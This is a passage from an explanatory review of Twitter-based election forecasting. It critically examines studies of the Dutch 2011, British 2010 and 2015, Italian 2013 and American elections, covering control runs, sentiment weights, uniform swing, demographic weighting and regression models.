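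The question is how much of this accuracy came from the tweets. Writing out the formula answers part of it. For party i, let c_i be the number of cleaned tweets on 16 February, d_i the number in the final week, and m_i the sentiment weight. The final score is d_i × m_i × (population weight), and the population weight has m_i × c_i in its denominator. So m_i cancels, and

estimate for party i ∝ q_i × d_i / c_i

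The symbol ∝ means the two sides are proportional, with the same constant for every party. The estimate is the party's standing in the mid-February polls, multiplied by the growth in its tweets since then. *Twiqs.nl* (Tjong Kim Sang, 2015) explains the method with a very similar rule. If the PvdA polls at 12 seats when 20% of tweets mention it, and that share is 25% just before the election, its forecast is 25/20 × 12 = 15 seats.

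The forecast would have been the same whatever sentiment weights the two researchers had obtained from their 1,678 labelled tweets, because they assumed that each party's weight stayed constant between the two dates. Sentiment could have affected the forecast only if they had labelled new tweets in the final week and found that the tone had changed. The published forecast is therefore not evidence for or against sentiment analysis.

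A party's rate of mentions per vote also cancels in the formula, so the method would work for a party like the German Pirates, provided that the rate stayed the same for two weeks. This is a much weaker assumption than equal rates for all parties, but news can still make it false. The FDP's mentions jumped in 2013 after a defeat in Bavaria, and a method like this one would have counted the jump as a gain in support.

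### The control run

Tjong Kim Sang and Bos suspected that the weights were doing most of the work, and designed a test. They supposed that every party appeared in the same number of tweets each day, so that the counts contained no information. They set all the sentiment weights to 1 and calculated new population weights. Each party now had one eleventh of the tweets, so the VVD's weight, for example, was

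(15/74) / (1/11) = 2.23

If every party is given the same tweet count in the final week, these weights reproduce the average of the two mid-February polls, apart from rounding and a remainder seat that went to the VVD. This forecast was 8 seats off, closer than the estimate from 28,704 tweets or either of the polls published the day before the vote.

The comparison with the final polls is mostly luck. Both mid-February polls were 10 seats off, which happened to be closer to the result than the same companies' polls two weeks later, and averaging and rounding reduced the error to 8 seats. This does not show that old polls are better than new ones, and Tjong Kim Sang and Bos described their finding as chance.

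Using the tweets made the forecast worse. The two forecasts start from the same polls and differ only in that one also uses the change in tweets, so the difference between 8 and 18 is due to the tweets. They improved the forecast only for the PVV. Tweets about the PVV grew more slowly than tweets about other parties, which lowered its estimate from 12 seats to 10, the number it won. The tweets moved the forecast away from the result for eight other groups, most of all for D66, which went from a correct 5 seats to 8. They made no difference for the remaining three.

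The polls were also closer to the result than the tweet estimate when measured in vote shares, so seat rounding does not explain the difference. If we treat each group's share of seats in the mid-February polls as its share of the vote, the polls' errors add up to 9.4 percentage points over the twelve groups, compared with 17.4 for the tweet estimate.

One election with eleven parties cannot show that changes in tweets never help, and Tjong Kim Sang and Bos said they did not know how to test whether the differences were statistically significant. They offered several explanations, including flaws in the weights and the possibility that tweets are poor predictors of political sentiment, but did not choose one. By 2015 Tjong Kim Sang was firmer, presenting the control run under the heading of predicting elections without tweets and concluding that tweets were not useful for predicting elections,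 "at least not this time".

### The earlier steps against the election result

Tjong Kim Sang and Bos scored the steps of 16 February against polls, so their paper does not show whether cleaning and sentiment brought the count closer to the votes. The last column below, which is not in their paper, adds up the gaps between the seats they published for each step and the seats the parties won.

| Step, tweets of 16 February | Offset from polls | Offset from result |
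|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 21 | 20 |
| One party per tweet | 29 | 28 |
| One tweet per user | 22 | 20 |
| Both rules | 25 | 24 |
| Both rules and sentiment weights | 23 | 22 |
| Population weights added | 2 | 8 |

The two columns agree closely. Cleaning made the estimate worse, and sentiment weights recovered only half of the lost accuracy, so the raw count was still the best estimate that used only tweets. The large improvement is in the last row, which adds polling data.

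These tweets are two weeks older than the votes, which might make them less accurate, but an estimate that Tjong Kim Sang presented in January 2012 suggests that later tweets would not have done much better. It used sentiment scores and apparently no population weights. His slide gives a deviation of 21 seats from the result, but the gaps in its table add up to 24. He also compared the estimated seats with a mock election held in Dutch high schools, since teenagers made up a third of Dutch Twitter users. The deviation was 22 seats, hardly better than for the real election.

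A forecast that repeated the 2007 Senate result would have been 34 seats off, because the CDA fell from 21 seats to 11 and the PVV, which had none, won 10. The raw count of a single day's tweets picked up much of both changes.

*Optimising Twitter-based Political Election Prediction with Relevance and Sentiment Filters* (2020) draws on far more labelled tweets from the same campaign. At least three people judged each of 5,375 tweets from the ten days up to and including the 2011 vote. Sanders and van den Bosch then removed different kinds of tweets and compared each party's share of the rest with the election result.

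| Tweets counted, 2011 | MAE in points |
|---|---|
| All labelled tweets | 2.65 |
| Negative tweets removed | 2.60 |
| Tweets naming several parties removed | 3.23 |
| Only tweets naming several parties | 1.99 |
| Only positive tweets | 3.36 |

Removing hostile tweets made almost no difference, and removing tweets that named several parties again made the estimate worse. The tweets naming several parties came closest to the result on their own, though there were only 820 of them. Counting only positive tweets, as in Bermingham and Smeaton's formula, gave the worst estimate of the five because it misses voters who do not praise their party on Twitter. Only 5% of the tweets about the PVV were positive, yet it won 12.7% of the vote, while 32% of those about D66 were positive and it won 8.5%.

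According to the abstract of the 2012 paper, better data and sentiment analysis mean that predictions "can be considerably improved" and come close to the polls. The offsets do not support this, because the cleaning rules and sentiment weights together left the estimate two seats further than the raw count from both the polls and the result. The estimate came close to the polls only after weights derived from the polls were applied, a step the abstract does not mention.

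Gayo-Avello's review contains a related error, in the opposite direction. It gives a mean absolute error of 0.89 points for the raw Dutch counts and 2 points for the full method, and concludes that the simpler approach worked better. The figure for the full method is correct, since an offset of 18 seats, averaged over twelve groups and divided by 75 seats, is 2 points. But 0.89 points corresponds to an offset of 8 seats, which came from the control run that used no tweets. The raw count of 16 February had an offset of 20 seats, which gives 2.2 points.

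## Adding party leaders and strength of feeling: the British election of 2015

Britain voted on 7 May 2015 after five years of coalition between the Conservatives, led by the prime minister David Cameron, and the Liberal Democrats. The polls had the Conservatives level with Labour, led by Ed Miliband. Two smaller parties were growing fast: the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which wanted Britain to leave the European Union, and the Scottish National Party (SNP), which wanted Scottish independence.

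Burnap, Gibson, Sloan, Southern and Williams, of the universities of Cardiff and Manchester, forecast the result from tweets in *140 Characters to Victory?*. They changed earlier methods by adding tweets about party leaders to tweets about parties, and by giving more weight to strongly worded praise than to mild praise. They also published their forecast before the vote, which nobody in Gayo-Avello's review had done. Cardiff University's *Twitter helps predict hung parliament* (2015) announced it on 27 March, nearly six weeks before the election.

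### Summing the scores

The team collected 13.9 million tweets that named a party or a leader. A lexicon program scored the strength of each tweet's wording, with positive scores for favourable words and negative scores for hostile ones.

They then dropped every tweet that contained more than one search term, because a single score cannot show which of two parties the feeling is about. The same rule made the Dutch estimates of 2011 worse. It also removes a tweet that praises Cameron and the Conservatives together, even though the person tweeting clearly supports the Conservatives.

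They also dropped tweets with scores below −1 and added up the scores of the rest. If party A has 300 tweets scored +1 and party B has 100 tweets scored +4, counting tweets gives A 75%. Summing scores gives A 300 and B 400, so B leads with 57%. Clearly hostile tweets affect neither total if the program recognises them.

The argument for weighting by strength is that a warm endorsement is better evidence of a vote than a lukewarm remark. But an enthusiast still has only one vote, and Törnberg found that the people who post most have the strongest feelings about parties. Weighting by strength therefore gives even more influence to users whom a tweet count already over-represents. The sum also grows with the number of tweets, as the Irish share of positive tweets did.

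### False matches

"Labour" can also mean work or childbirth, and "greens" can mean vegetables or another country's Green party. The team estimated that 78.9% of the "Labour" tweets and only 19.4% of the "Greens" tweets were about the British parties, and reduced the two scores accordingly.

This correction is accurate only if the irrelevant tweets have the same average score as the relevant ones. In an invented set of 1,000 tweets containing "greens", 194 are about the party and have an average score of 1, so the party's true score is 194. The other 806 are mostly about food and have an average score of 2. The method adds all the scores to get 194 + 1,612 = 1,806, then multiplies by 0.194 to get 350, which is 80% too high. The same difference in tone would matter much less for Labour, because only about a fifth of its tweets were irrelevant.

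### Party plus leader

If P_i is a party's summed score and L_i is its leader's, then

estimate for party i = (P_i + L_i) / Σ (P_j + L_j)

The Conservatives had a party score of 0.107 and a leader score of 0.404, which add up to 0.511. Dividing by the total for all parties, about 1.75, gives 29.2%.

Tweets about Cameron supplied nearly four fifths of the Conservatives' score. Using only party names would have given the party about 12% of the vote, and using only leaders would have given it at least 40%. The Conservatives won 37.7% in Great Britain, so adding the leaders removed most of a very large error in their estimate.

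The difficulty is that the team had no evidence for adding the two scores with equal weight. A more general version of the formula has a weight w for leaders:

estimate for party i = (P_i + w·L_i) / Σ (P_j + w·L_j)

Setting w to 0 leaves only the party names, and setting it to 1 gives the published forecast. Larger values move the Conservative estimate closer to the one from leaders alone, so some value above 1 would have matched the party's result exactly. Nobody could have known that value in March 2015, and it would also have changed the estimate for every other party. A researcher could have chosen w by testing the formula on an earlier British election, such as 2010, but that campaign had different leaders.

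Other counts from 2015 suggest why the Conservatives depended so heavily on their leader. The New Statesman (2015) published campaign figures from ElectUK, an app made by Tata Consultancy Services. UKIP had the most mentions of any party, with 945,000, followed by Labour with 881,000 and the SNP with 587,000, while the Conservatives were not in the top three. Miliband had 694,000 mentions and Cameron 616,000, so plain counts of parties and leaders together would have put Labour well ahead of the Conservatives. However, Mark Shephard also analysed Twitter during the campaign and found more mentions of Cameron than of Miliband, so even the order of the two main leaders depended on who collected the tweets.

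### From votes to seats

Each of Britain's 650 constituencies elects one member of parliament, the candidate with the most votes, so a party's number of seats depends on where its votes are. The team converted votes to seats by uniform swing, which assumes that each party's share changes by the same number of points everywhere:

share in a constituency = share there in 2010 + (forecast national share − national share in 2010)

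For example, the Conservatives beat Labour by 4.6 points in Halesowen and Rowley Regis, near Birmingham, in 2010. The table applies the forecast's national changes, rounded to whole percentages for 2015, to this seat and compares the outcome with the official figures from UK Parliament's *Election for the constituency of Halesowen and Rowley Regis on 7 May*.

| Party | Share in 2010 | Forecast national change | Forecast share | Share in 2015 |
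|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 41.2% | −6.9 | 34.3% | 43.2% |
| Labour | 36.6% | −0.7 | 35.9% | 36.2% |
| UKIP | 6.4% | +20.8 | 27.2% | 16.6% |
| Liberal Democrat | 14.8% | −18.6 | −3.8% | 2.1% |

The calculation gives the seat to Labour, but the Conservatives held it by seven points. Labour's forecast share was almost exactly right. The error was in the Conservative share, which the forecast had falling nationally by 6.2 points more than Labour's. On these figures, Labour would have taken every seat where it had finished less than 6.2 points behind the Conservatives in 2010, which is how it could win more seats with slightly fewer votes.

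The negative share for the Liberal Democrats shows a flaw in uniform swing, which subtracted 18.6 points from the party in a place where it had only 14.8. Fisher and Lewis-Beck point out in *Forecasting the 2015 British General Election* that the party's actual national fall of 15.5 points was also impossible in 152 constituencies. Uniform swing from the correct vote shares would still have given roughly the right number of Liberal Democrat seats, but they think the wrong model would have produced a good answer by chance.

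The method failed in Scotland. It forecast that the SNP would win 9% of the British vote. The SNP stands only in Scotland, where slightly under 10% of Great Britain's votes are cast, so it would have needed more than nine in ten Scottish votes to reach that share. That would have won it practically every Scottish seat, but the forecast gave it only nine of the 59.

The contradiction arises because the SNP won only 1.7% of the British vote in 2010. Uniform swing turns the forecast rise to 9% into a gain of about seven points in each Scottish constituency. The SNP had averaged 20% in Scotland and Labour 42%, so seven points would win the SNP only a few more seats. But Scotland casts only about a tenth of British votes, so a rise of seven points across Britain should have become a rise of about 75 points in Scotland.

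A perfect vote forecast would not have solved this. The SNP gained 3.2 points across Great Britain, and adding 3.2 points in each Scottish constituency would have left it far behind Labour. But it gained 30 points in Scotland and won 56 seats there. Calculating the Scottish swing separately solves this problem. Fisher and Lewis-Beck did so with the final polls, and their projection gave the SNP 55 seats.

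Two other projects handled constituencies differently. Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan combined national polls with polls of individual constituencies, using a new swing model to reconcile them, and forecast 53 SNP seats. Bright (2015), in *Could social media forecast political movements?*, added up Twitter mentions in each constituency. This avoids assuming a national swing, but he found that the results were highly inaccurate and underestimated support for the large parties.

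### The forecast and the result

Fisher and Lewis-Beck list the forecast's vote shares in whole numbers, with the Conservatives at 30%, above the 29.2% from the scores. The next table compares their figures with the official votes in Great Britain. Hawkins, Keen and Nakatudde (2015) compiled the official votes for the House of Commons Library in *General Election 2015*. The table also shows the seats that the final polls implied and the seats each party won in 2010. The Conservative totals include the Speaker, who chairs the House of Commons.

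| Party | Forecast votes | Votes won | Forecast seats | Seats from final polls | Seats in 2010 | Seats won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 30% | 37.7% | 285 | 270 | 307 | 331 |
| Labour | 29% | 31.2% | 306 | 285 | 258 | 232 |
| UKIP | 24% | 12.9% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Liberal Democrat | 5% | 8.1% | 21 | 19 | 57 | 8 |
| SNP | 9% | 4.9% | 9 | 55 | 6 | 56 |
| Green | 2% | 3.8% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
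| Plaid Cymru (Wales) | 0% | 0.6% | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Offset from result | | | 184 | 128 | 150 | |

The Twitter forecast of vote shares had an MAE of about 4.4 points, slightly better than the 4.8 from repeating the 2010 result. The final polls had an error of 1.3 points, even though 2015 became notorious for bad polling. UKIP accounted for more than a third of the Twitter forecast's total error. The forecast gave it 23.8% before rounding, nearly twice its real share.

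The seat forecast was less accurate than assuming that nothing would change. It gave Labour 74 seats too many, although it underestimated Labour's vote by only about two points. About half of the excess came from Scotland, where Labour lost 40 seats to the SNP. Much of the rest came from English and Welsh seats like Halesowen, where the forecast showed the Conservatives' lead shrinking but it hardly changed.

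The forecast from tweets got the direction of the three largest changes right but exaggerated their size. Support for UKIP and the SNP rose steeply, and the Liberal Democrats lost about two thirds of their vote. Of the twelve academic forecasts that Fisher and Lewis-Beck reviewed, this was the only one to exaggerate all three changes, and most of the others predicted too little change. An insurgent party attracts attention faster than votes, as the German Pirates had, and the formula doesn't correct for that.

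All twelve groups presented their forecasts at a conference at the London School of Economics on the day of Cardiff's announcement, and all expected a hung parliament, in which no party has a majority. Betting markets put the chance of a Conservative majority at 6% in the final week. The Conservatives won 330 seats, four more than they needed. Almost everyone therefore made the most important error, which was to miss the Conservative majority. That year's misleading polls do not excuse the Twitter forecast, which did not use them and still put the two main parties a point apart. It ranked fifth of the twelve for accuracy on Conservative seats, last on Labour seats, and last on SNP seats among the eight forecasts that included the party.

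The long lead time does little to explain the forecast's error either. Fisher and Lewis-Beck found that forecasts made closer to the vote were not systematically better, and the most accurate forecast of Conservative seats, 296, used year-old local election results.

### Leaders in the Italian election of 2013

In Italy, there is even more reason to count leaders' names as mentions of their parties. Caldarelli, Chessa and colleagues (2014) note in *A Multi-Level Geographical Study of Italian Political Elections from Twitter Data* that some parties put the leader's name in their logo. They collected 3.4 million tweets from the month around the parliamentary election of 24 and 25 February 2013 and counted only politicians' names. The main contenders were the centre-left Democratic Party (PD); the centre-right People of Freedom (PDL); the Five Star Movement (M5S), a new protest party; and Civic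 Choice, a centrist party founded by the prime minister, Mario Monti.

The table compares their tweet counts with the votes, here rescaled to add up to 100% for the parties they counted.

| Party | Names counted | Vote share | Tweet share, 10 days before | Tweet share, 1 day before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M5S | Grillo | 27.7% | 16.9% | 22.4% |
| PD | Bersani, Renzi | 27.5% | 21.1% | 22.3% |
| PDL | Berlusconi | 23.3% | 26.0% | 25.2% |
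| Civic Choice | Monti | 9.0% | 13.1% | 13.7% |
| Five small parties | Their leaders | 12.5% | 23.0% | 16.4% |
| MAE in points | | | 6.9 | 4.2 |

The error fell as the election approached, unlike in Germany in 2009, mainly because the M5S gained ground and the small parties lost ground. Caldarelli and colleagues stress that tweets showed the strength of the M5S and the weakness of Civic Choice, both of which surprised most people. They also used users' profiles to locate tweets in the north, centre and south, and found that the counts put the right party first in each area, though the winners differed. The counts were unreliable for smaller regions.

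But the PDL led the tweets and finished third, and Monti's party had a share of tweets one and a half times its share of the vote. Caldarelli and colleagues suggested after the fact that, because Monti was prime minister and Silvio Berlusconi a former one, many of the tweets probably concerned their public actions rather than voting intentions. Berlusconi was also on trial and had caused a stir by proposing to abolish a property tax. Twitter's limit on search results reduced the counts for the most popular names, so Berlusconi's true lead in mentions may have been larger.

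Including a leader's name adds a source of error, because newspapers and voters discuss a prime minister whether or not there is an election. Cameron was prime minister when the British team collected its tweets, and the sum does not show how much of his score reflected support for his party and how much reflected his being prime minister.

The Italian researchers also had to decide which names to count. They counted two politicians for the PD, Pier Luigi Bersani and Matteo Renzi, and one for each of its main rivals. Even with two names, the PD's estimated share was about five points too low. Adding a third name would have raised it, but there is no rule for how many names to include.

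They also compared how fast mentions were growing. Their measure, relative support, divides the rate of new mentions of one party by the rate for another, so a value above 1 favours the first party. It ranked most pairs correctly but could not separate the PDL from either of its larger rivals, with values of 0.9 ± 0.3 against the M5S and 0.8 ± 0.2 against the PD. It also understated large differences. The M5S won about three times as many votes as Civic Choice, but its relative support was 1.8.

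### Candidates and leaders in Britain in 2010

Counting mentions of politicians had worked much better in the previous British election. Tweetminster, a website that followed political tweets, projected the national vote from mentions of candidates. According to Research Live's *Tweetminster buzzing over election prediction*, the projection was 35% for the Conservatives, 30% for Labour, 27% for the Liberal Democrats and 8% for others. Its average error was 1.75 points, equal to that of three established pollsters and smaller than YouGov's.

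Kalampokis, Karamanou and colleagues (2017), in *On Predicting Election Results using Twitter and Linked Open Data*, studied that election again with a better way to handle ambiguous names. They collected 84,375 tweets and 25,241 retweets with hashtags such as #ge2010 and used a program to pick out the names of people and organisations. They looked up each name in DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia that also records politicians' parties. A search for "Cameron" returned David Cameron, the film director James Cameron and the actress Cameron Diaz, among others. The program chose the entry whose subject categories most resembled those of the British parties.

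This method resolves false matches one name at a time, so it does not require assuming that irrelevant tweets have the same tone as relevant ones. But it also makes mistakes. For example, the program labelled the Conservative politician William Hague as a place, searched for a place of that name and found nothing. It matched 3,712 of 6,392 names.

Their tweets divide among the three main parties almost as the votes did.

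| Party | Tweets | Tweet share | Vote share among the three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 16,992 | 41.9% | 40.9% |
| Labour | 13,751 | 33.9% | 32.9% |
| Liberal Democrat | 9,851 | 24.3% | 26.2% |

The gaps average 1.3 points without any sentiment analysis. But the count includes only three parties of similar prominence, each with a leader in the televised debates, and the researchers made it years after the result. By 2015 UKIP had more mentions than any of the three, and a count that left it out could not have forecast that year's election.

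Fabio Franch also studied the 2010 election, in *(Wisdom of the Crowds)²* (2013). He combined sentiment towards the three leaders on Twitter and other sites with daily opinion polls, and came closer to the result than the traditional polls. Because the polls were part of his estimate, its accuracy does not show how much the tweets contributed. Finding out would require a control run without the polls, like the Dutch one.

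A similar combination failed in Britain in 2015. Researchers from the Information Technology Institute, the University of Warwick and City University London had merged social media data with polls to forecast the Greek election that January and, according to the New Statesman, had beaten all 31 polls. In Britain the same approach gave Labour 34% and the Conservatives 33%. The final polls were close to this, with both parties on 34%, and the true shares lay outside their margins of error.

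## Correcting for who tweets and fitting tweets to polls

In the 2011 Dutch forecast, Tjong Kim Sang and Bos scaled each party's tweet count to match the polls. Pollsters instead correct an unrepresentative sample by grouping people by traits such as age, sex and region, then weighting each group to match its share of voters. Twitter profiles rarely state these traits, so researchers using this method have to infer them first.

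### Weighting each group by its share of voters

Let W_j be the share of all voters who belong to group j, and s_j the share of sampled users in that group who support a party. The weighted estimate, which survey researchers call post-stratification, is

estimate = Σ W_j × s_j

In an invented election, a researcher has inferred the age and preferred party of 1,000 users.

| | Under 45 | 45 and over | All users |
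|---|---|---|---|
| Users in the sample | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Users supporting party A | 60% | 40% | 56% |
| Share of voters | 40% | 60% | |
| Weight per user | 0.5 | 3 | |

The weighted estimate for A is 0.40 × 60% + 0.60 × 40% = 48%, so A loses its majority. Each older user now counts six times as much as a younger one, which makes the estimate noisier. The effective sample formula used earlier for prolific users, with weights in place of tweet counts, gives these 1,000 people an effective sample size of 500.

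### Age weights in the American election of 2008

Gayo-Avello tried correcting for age in the tweets he had collected from the 2008 presidential campaign, which had overstated Barack Obama's support. He searched public records for his users' names and locations and found the ages of about 2,500 of them. People aged 30 to 44 made up 54.5% of these users but 29% of voters, while people aged 45 or over made up about 22% of the users and 53% of voters. He then weighted each age group by its turnout.

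| State | Obama's share | Estimate, all users | Estimate, weighted by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 62.3% | 62.7% | 62.5% |
| Florida | 51.4% | 66.2% | 63.6% |
| Indiana | 50.5% | 64.7% | 59.1% |
| Missouri | 50.1% | 68.1% | 66.9% |
| North Carolina | 50.2% | 66.6% | 68.2% |
| Ohio | 52.3% | 59.8% | 58.4% |
| Texas | 44.1% | 64.4% | 63.4% |
| MAE in points | | 13.10 | 11.61 |

These weights use turnout from 2004, which a forecaster could have known before the vote. Using 2008 turnout gave almost the same error, 11.63, so the outdated turnout figures do not explain the error.

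More than half of the improvement came from Indiana. If the users of known age were spread across the states like the rest, about 130 of them lived there, and the typical random error in a sample of that size is over four points. The weighted estimate also leaves out everyone whose age Gayo-Avello could not find, so some of the gain may come from the change of sample. At its error rates on declared voters, the lexicon that assigned the votes would have given Obama about half the vote even in a state where nobody supported him, so no set of weights could have brought Texas down to 44%.

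Location was another source of bias. In most of the states, Gayo-Avello found more Twitter users per head in densely populated counties, which also voted more Democratic. Population density and Twitter use had a correlation of 0.95 in California. They were not correlated in Missouri and Texas, the two states with the largest errors, so higher Twitter use in cities cannot explain those errors.

Dutch researchers later used software to infer the age and gender of people who tweeted about parties before two elections in the Netherlands, and adjusted the party counts to match the people who voted. The adjustment helped slightly in the election where the correlation between tweets and votes had been 0.86, but not in the one where it was already 0.97. The researchers suspected that poor estimates of age had limited the improvement.

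### Learning users' traits from voter records

Errors in the inferred traits put people in the wrong group. Barberá (2016), in *Less is more?*, worked on this problem with far more data. He matched American accounts that had posted tweets with a location to the public voter registers of 15 states, accepting a match only if the first name, last name and county fitted exactly one voter and one account. This gave him 233,132 users, about 202,000 of whom had accounts he could still read. The registers of some states leave out some traits, so he knew the age of nearly all of these users but the party registration of only 174,000, the gender of 130,000 and the race of 40,000. He estimated their income from the market value of their homes.

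He then trained classifiers on the words and emoji in these users' tweets, their profile descriptions, and the verified accounts they followed. The table compares the best classifier, tested on users it had not seen, with a baseline that always guesses the most common category.

| Trait | Categories | Always guessing the most common | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 51.2% | 89.6% |
| Age | 3 | 37.2% | 69.1% |
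| Race or ethnicity | 4 | 67.6% | 80.0% |
| Party registration | 3 | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| Voted in 2012 | 2 | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| Income | 3 | 42.7% | 47.3% |

The classifier predicts gender well but does poorly on the traits that matter most in an election. It got the party wrong for nearly half the users. Barberá attributed this to most people neither tweeting about politics nor following political accounts. Over 19 months, 83% of a random panel of 500,000 American users never used any of his keywords for seven issues, including health care, immigration and terrorism.

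Users who match a voter register are unusual, because they give their real names and have registered to vote. Barberá therefore also tested the version of his classifier used for the panel, which relies on the accounts a user follows, on a random sample of users whose traits paid workers had judged from names and photographs. The workers thought that 9% of these users were 40 or over. The classifier found most of them, but it also labelled so many younger people as 40 or over that only 12% of the users in that group looked that old to the workers. Photographs are an imperfect guide to age, and older users may be less likely to post one. But if the workers were even roughly right, a researcher who gives extra weight to the users it labels as 40 or over is mostly giving it to younger people.

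Barberá used a second set of classifiers to judge whether the panel's tweets about Obama, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump were supportive, and weighted the results to match a survey of more than 50,000 Americans. In 2015 the weighted score for Obama had a correlation of 0.70 with his approval in the polls. Over the whole period to the summer of 2016, the correlation was −0.16, because his approval rose and the score did not. For Clinton and Trump, the correlations with their poll ratings were 0.76 and 0.53. He concluded that even adjusted tweets were not a good replacement for surveys, though changes on Twitter sometimes came before changes in the polls.

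These correlations are a weak test of the weights, because a correlation ignores whether a score is too high or too low overall, which is what weighting is meant to correct. Weighting also could hardly change the total, because the groups appeared to hold similar opinions. Across 16 groups, from Republicans to people on low incomes, and all three politicians, the share of supportive tweets ranged only from 28% to 38%. Actual Democrats and Republicans differed far more than that about Obama.

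### Who tweets within each group

Suppose that a researcher knew every user's age exactly. The weighted estimate would still have an error of

error = Σ W_j × (s_j − v_j)

where v_j is the party's support among all voters in group j, including those who never tweet. Weighting makes the groups the right size. It does nothing about the difference between s_j and v_j, because the sample contains no information on the people who stay silent.

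In the invented election, 40% of the older users supported A. If only 30% of all older voters did, A's real share would be 42%, and the weighted estimate of 48% would be six points too high. Collecting more tweets from the same sort of older people would not help.

This probably explains why age weights did so little in 2008. Gayo-Avello concluded that McCain's supporters tweeted much less than Obama's. If that was true at every age, the older users he gave more weight were also more Democratic than older voters as a whole. He warned that when the people who don't tweet mostly support one side, their silence can matter more than the collected data.

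Finer groups reduce the problem if they separate people who tweet from people who do not. The most useful trait to group by is how someone voted last time, because it is closely related to their next vote and, on Twitter, to their urge to post. Pollsters ask respondents how they voted, but a researcher with only tweets has to infer it from the same posts used to estimate the current vote.

### Tweets as one input in a regression

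Another approach leaves the sample as it is and learns from past results how far to trust it. A regression is an equation whose coefficients a researcher chooses so that it fits known results as closely as possible. For American congressional districts it might be

vote share = a + b × tweet share + c × incumbency + d × past vote

The coefficient b is the difference in vote share associated with one extra point of tweet share, between districts that match on the other variables. If tweets add no information beyond past votes, b will be close to zero.

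In *More Tweets, More Votes* (2013), DiGrazia, McKelvey and colleagues estimated such equations for US House elections. They started with a random tenth of all tweets from the three months before the 2010 and 2012 elections and kept the 542,969 that named a Republican or Democratic candidate. Tweet share was the Republican's fraction of the mentions in each district.

| 2010, 406 districts | Tweet share only | With other variables |
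|---|---|---|
| Votes per point of tweet share | 0.268 | 0.022 |
| Votes for a Republican incumbent | | 11.06 |
| Votes per point of McCain's 2008 share | | 0.776 |
| Variation in vote share explained | 26% | 92% |

The figures in the first three rows are percentage points of the Republican's vote share. The other variables included age, race, income and mentions on CNN.

When tweet share is the only predictor, a Republican with 80% of the mentions is predicted to get about eight points more of the vote than one with 50%. Once the equation includes incumbency and the district's 2008 vote, the predicted difference falls to 0.7 points. DiGrazia and colleagues stressed that the coefficient remained statistically distinguishable from zero, but it was less than a tenth of its original size. Counting users instead of tweets gave nearly the same result, so the result was not due to a few prolific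 accounts.

They offered two explanations for why mentions should correlate with votes even when the tweets are hostile. People may prefer to name things they like, or they may attack only candidates who look strong. If the second explanation is right, tweets are less useful for forecasting, because they largely reflect what everybody already expects.

One of the team, Fabio Rojas, wrote in the Washington Post that they had predicted the winner in 404 of 406 competitive races. Roll Call's *Twitter Can't Yet Predict Elections* objected that most of these races were contested but not competitive. Its author's newsletter had rated just over 100 House seats as less than safe that year, and more than 90% of representatives seeking re-election had won in 19 of the previous 23 elections. Tweet share alone explains far too little of the vote to pick 404 winners, so the forecast must have relied on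 the other variables. The equation was also fitted to the same election it was used to predict.

In a more direct comparison from Gayo-Avello's review, a regression correctly predicted the winner in 81.5% of races without candidates' tweets and in 83.8% with them.

### A model trained on 2010 and tested on 2012

An equation fitted to one election may capture quirks that do not recur. Huberty (2013), in *Multi-cycle forecasting of Congressional elections with social media*, tested this by training a model on the 2010 House elections and publishing daily forecasts, with nearly all his code, before the 2012 elections.

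His model learned which two-word phrases in tweets about a race were associated with a Democratic or a Republican win, without using the number of tweets or a list of positive and negative words. He replaced candidates' names with markers for their party, so that "congressman Smith" in one district and "congressman Jones" in another became the same phrase if both were Democrats. He had about 260,000 tweets for 313 districts in 2010 and 1.3 million for 369 districts in 2012. The table compares the model with predicting that the party holding each seat would keep it.

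| Districts | Number | Model correct | Holding party wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic seats, 2010 | 200 | 86% | 69% |
| Republican seats, 2010 | 113 | 99% | 98% |
| Democratic seats, 2012 | 159 | 85% | 90% |
| Republican seats, 2012 | 189 | 90% | 91% |
| New seats, 2012 | 21 | 67% | |

The 2010 figures come from tweets that the model had not seen in training. In Democratic seats, the model beat the baseline by a wide margin that year but lost to it in 2012. Its accuracy in those seats hardly changed, but the baseline's improved, because 2010 was a disastrous year for sitting Democrats and 2012 was an ordinary one. The model's most influential phrases, such as "congressman" next to a candidate's name, mainly identified the incumbent. Huberty concluded that this part of the forecast had carried over to 2012, while the adjustments for the issues of the day had not.

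He also added simpler measures from tweets to an equation containing the previous vote share in each district.

| Variation in 2010 vote share explained | Tweets only | Previous vote only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tweets naming the Republican | 16% | 70% | 71% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 3% | 78% | 79% |

The two rows cover slightly different sets of districts. Both tweet measures were statistically significant in the combined equations, as in the study by DiGrazia and colleagues, and both added one percentage point. In the 2012 forecasts, an equation without tweets did about as well as the full one. In races decided by ten points or less, where a forecast would be most useful, the equation with the share of tweets picked the winner 63% of the time in 2010 and 53% in 2012, barely better than chance.

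Huberty's tweet counts suggest why tweet share predicts votes well until the equation includes past votes. In 2012, the typical Democratic incumbent had 585 tweets and the typical Republican challenger had 164. Incumbents attract attention and also win, so the count is largely an indirect measure of incumbency.

### Adding tweets to polls

Polls are harder to beat than past votes because they are recent. The University of Warwick and its partners used tweets to adjust polls in their combined forecast for Britain in 2015. *Computer scientists use Twitter to predict UK general election result* (2015), the university's announcement on the day of the vote, describes how the team counted each day the users who mentioned a party and those who expressed a negative opinion of it, then fed both numbers into a model along with the party's share in the polls. Adam Tsakalidis, who developed the core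 of the model, said that its forecast for Greece that January had beaten the three exit polls as well as the opinion polls.

The Conservatives won by 6.5 points in Great Britain. The final polls had them level with Labour, and the combined forecast had Labour ahead by one point, so the tweets did not correct the polls' error, and the forecast was slightly worse on the lead. This comparison is rough, and a full test would run the same model without the tweet counts, in Greece as well as in Britain, because beating the polls in one election could come from a better way of averaging them rather than from the tweets.

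Many American states have few polls, and some have none for weeks. Nicholas Beauchamp, a political scientist at Northeastern University, used tweets to fill these gaps in *Predicting and Interpolating State‐Level Polls Using Twitter Textual Data* (2017). He combined 1,200 state polls from the 2012 presidential campaign with more than 100 million political tweets from known states. His model learned which words became more or less common in a state's tweets as its polls changed. With thousands of words and only 1,200 polls, some words will match the polls by chance, so he used a method that penalizes large coefficients and keeps only a limited set of words.

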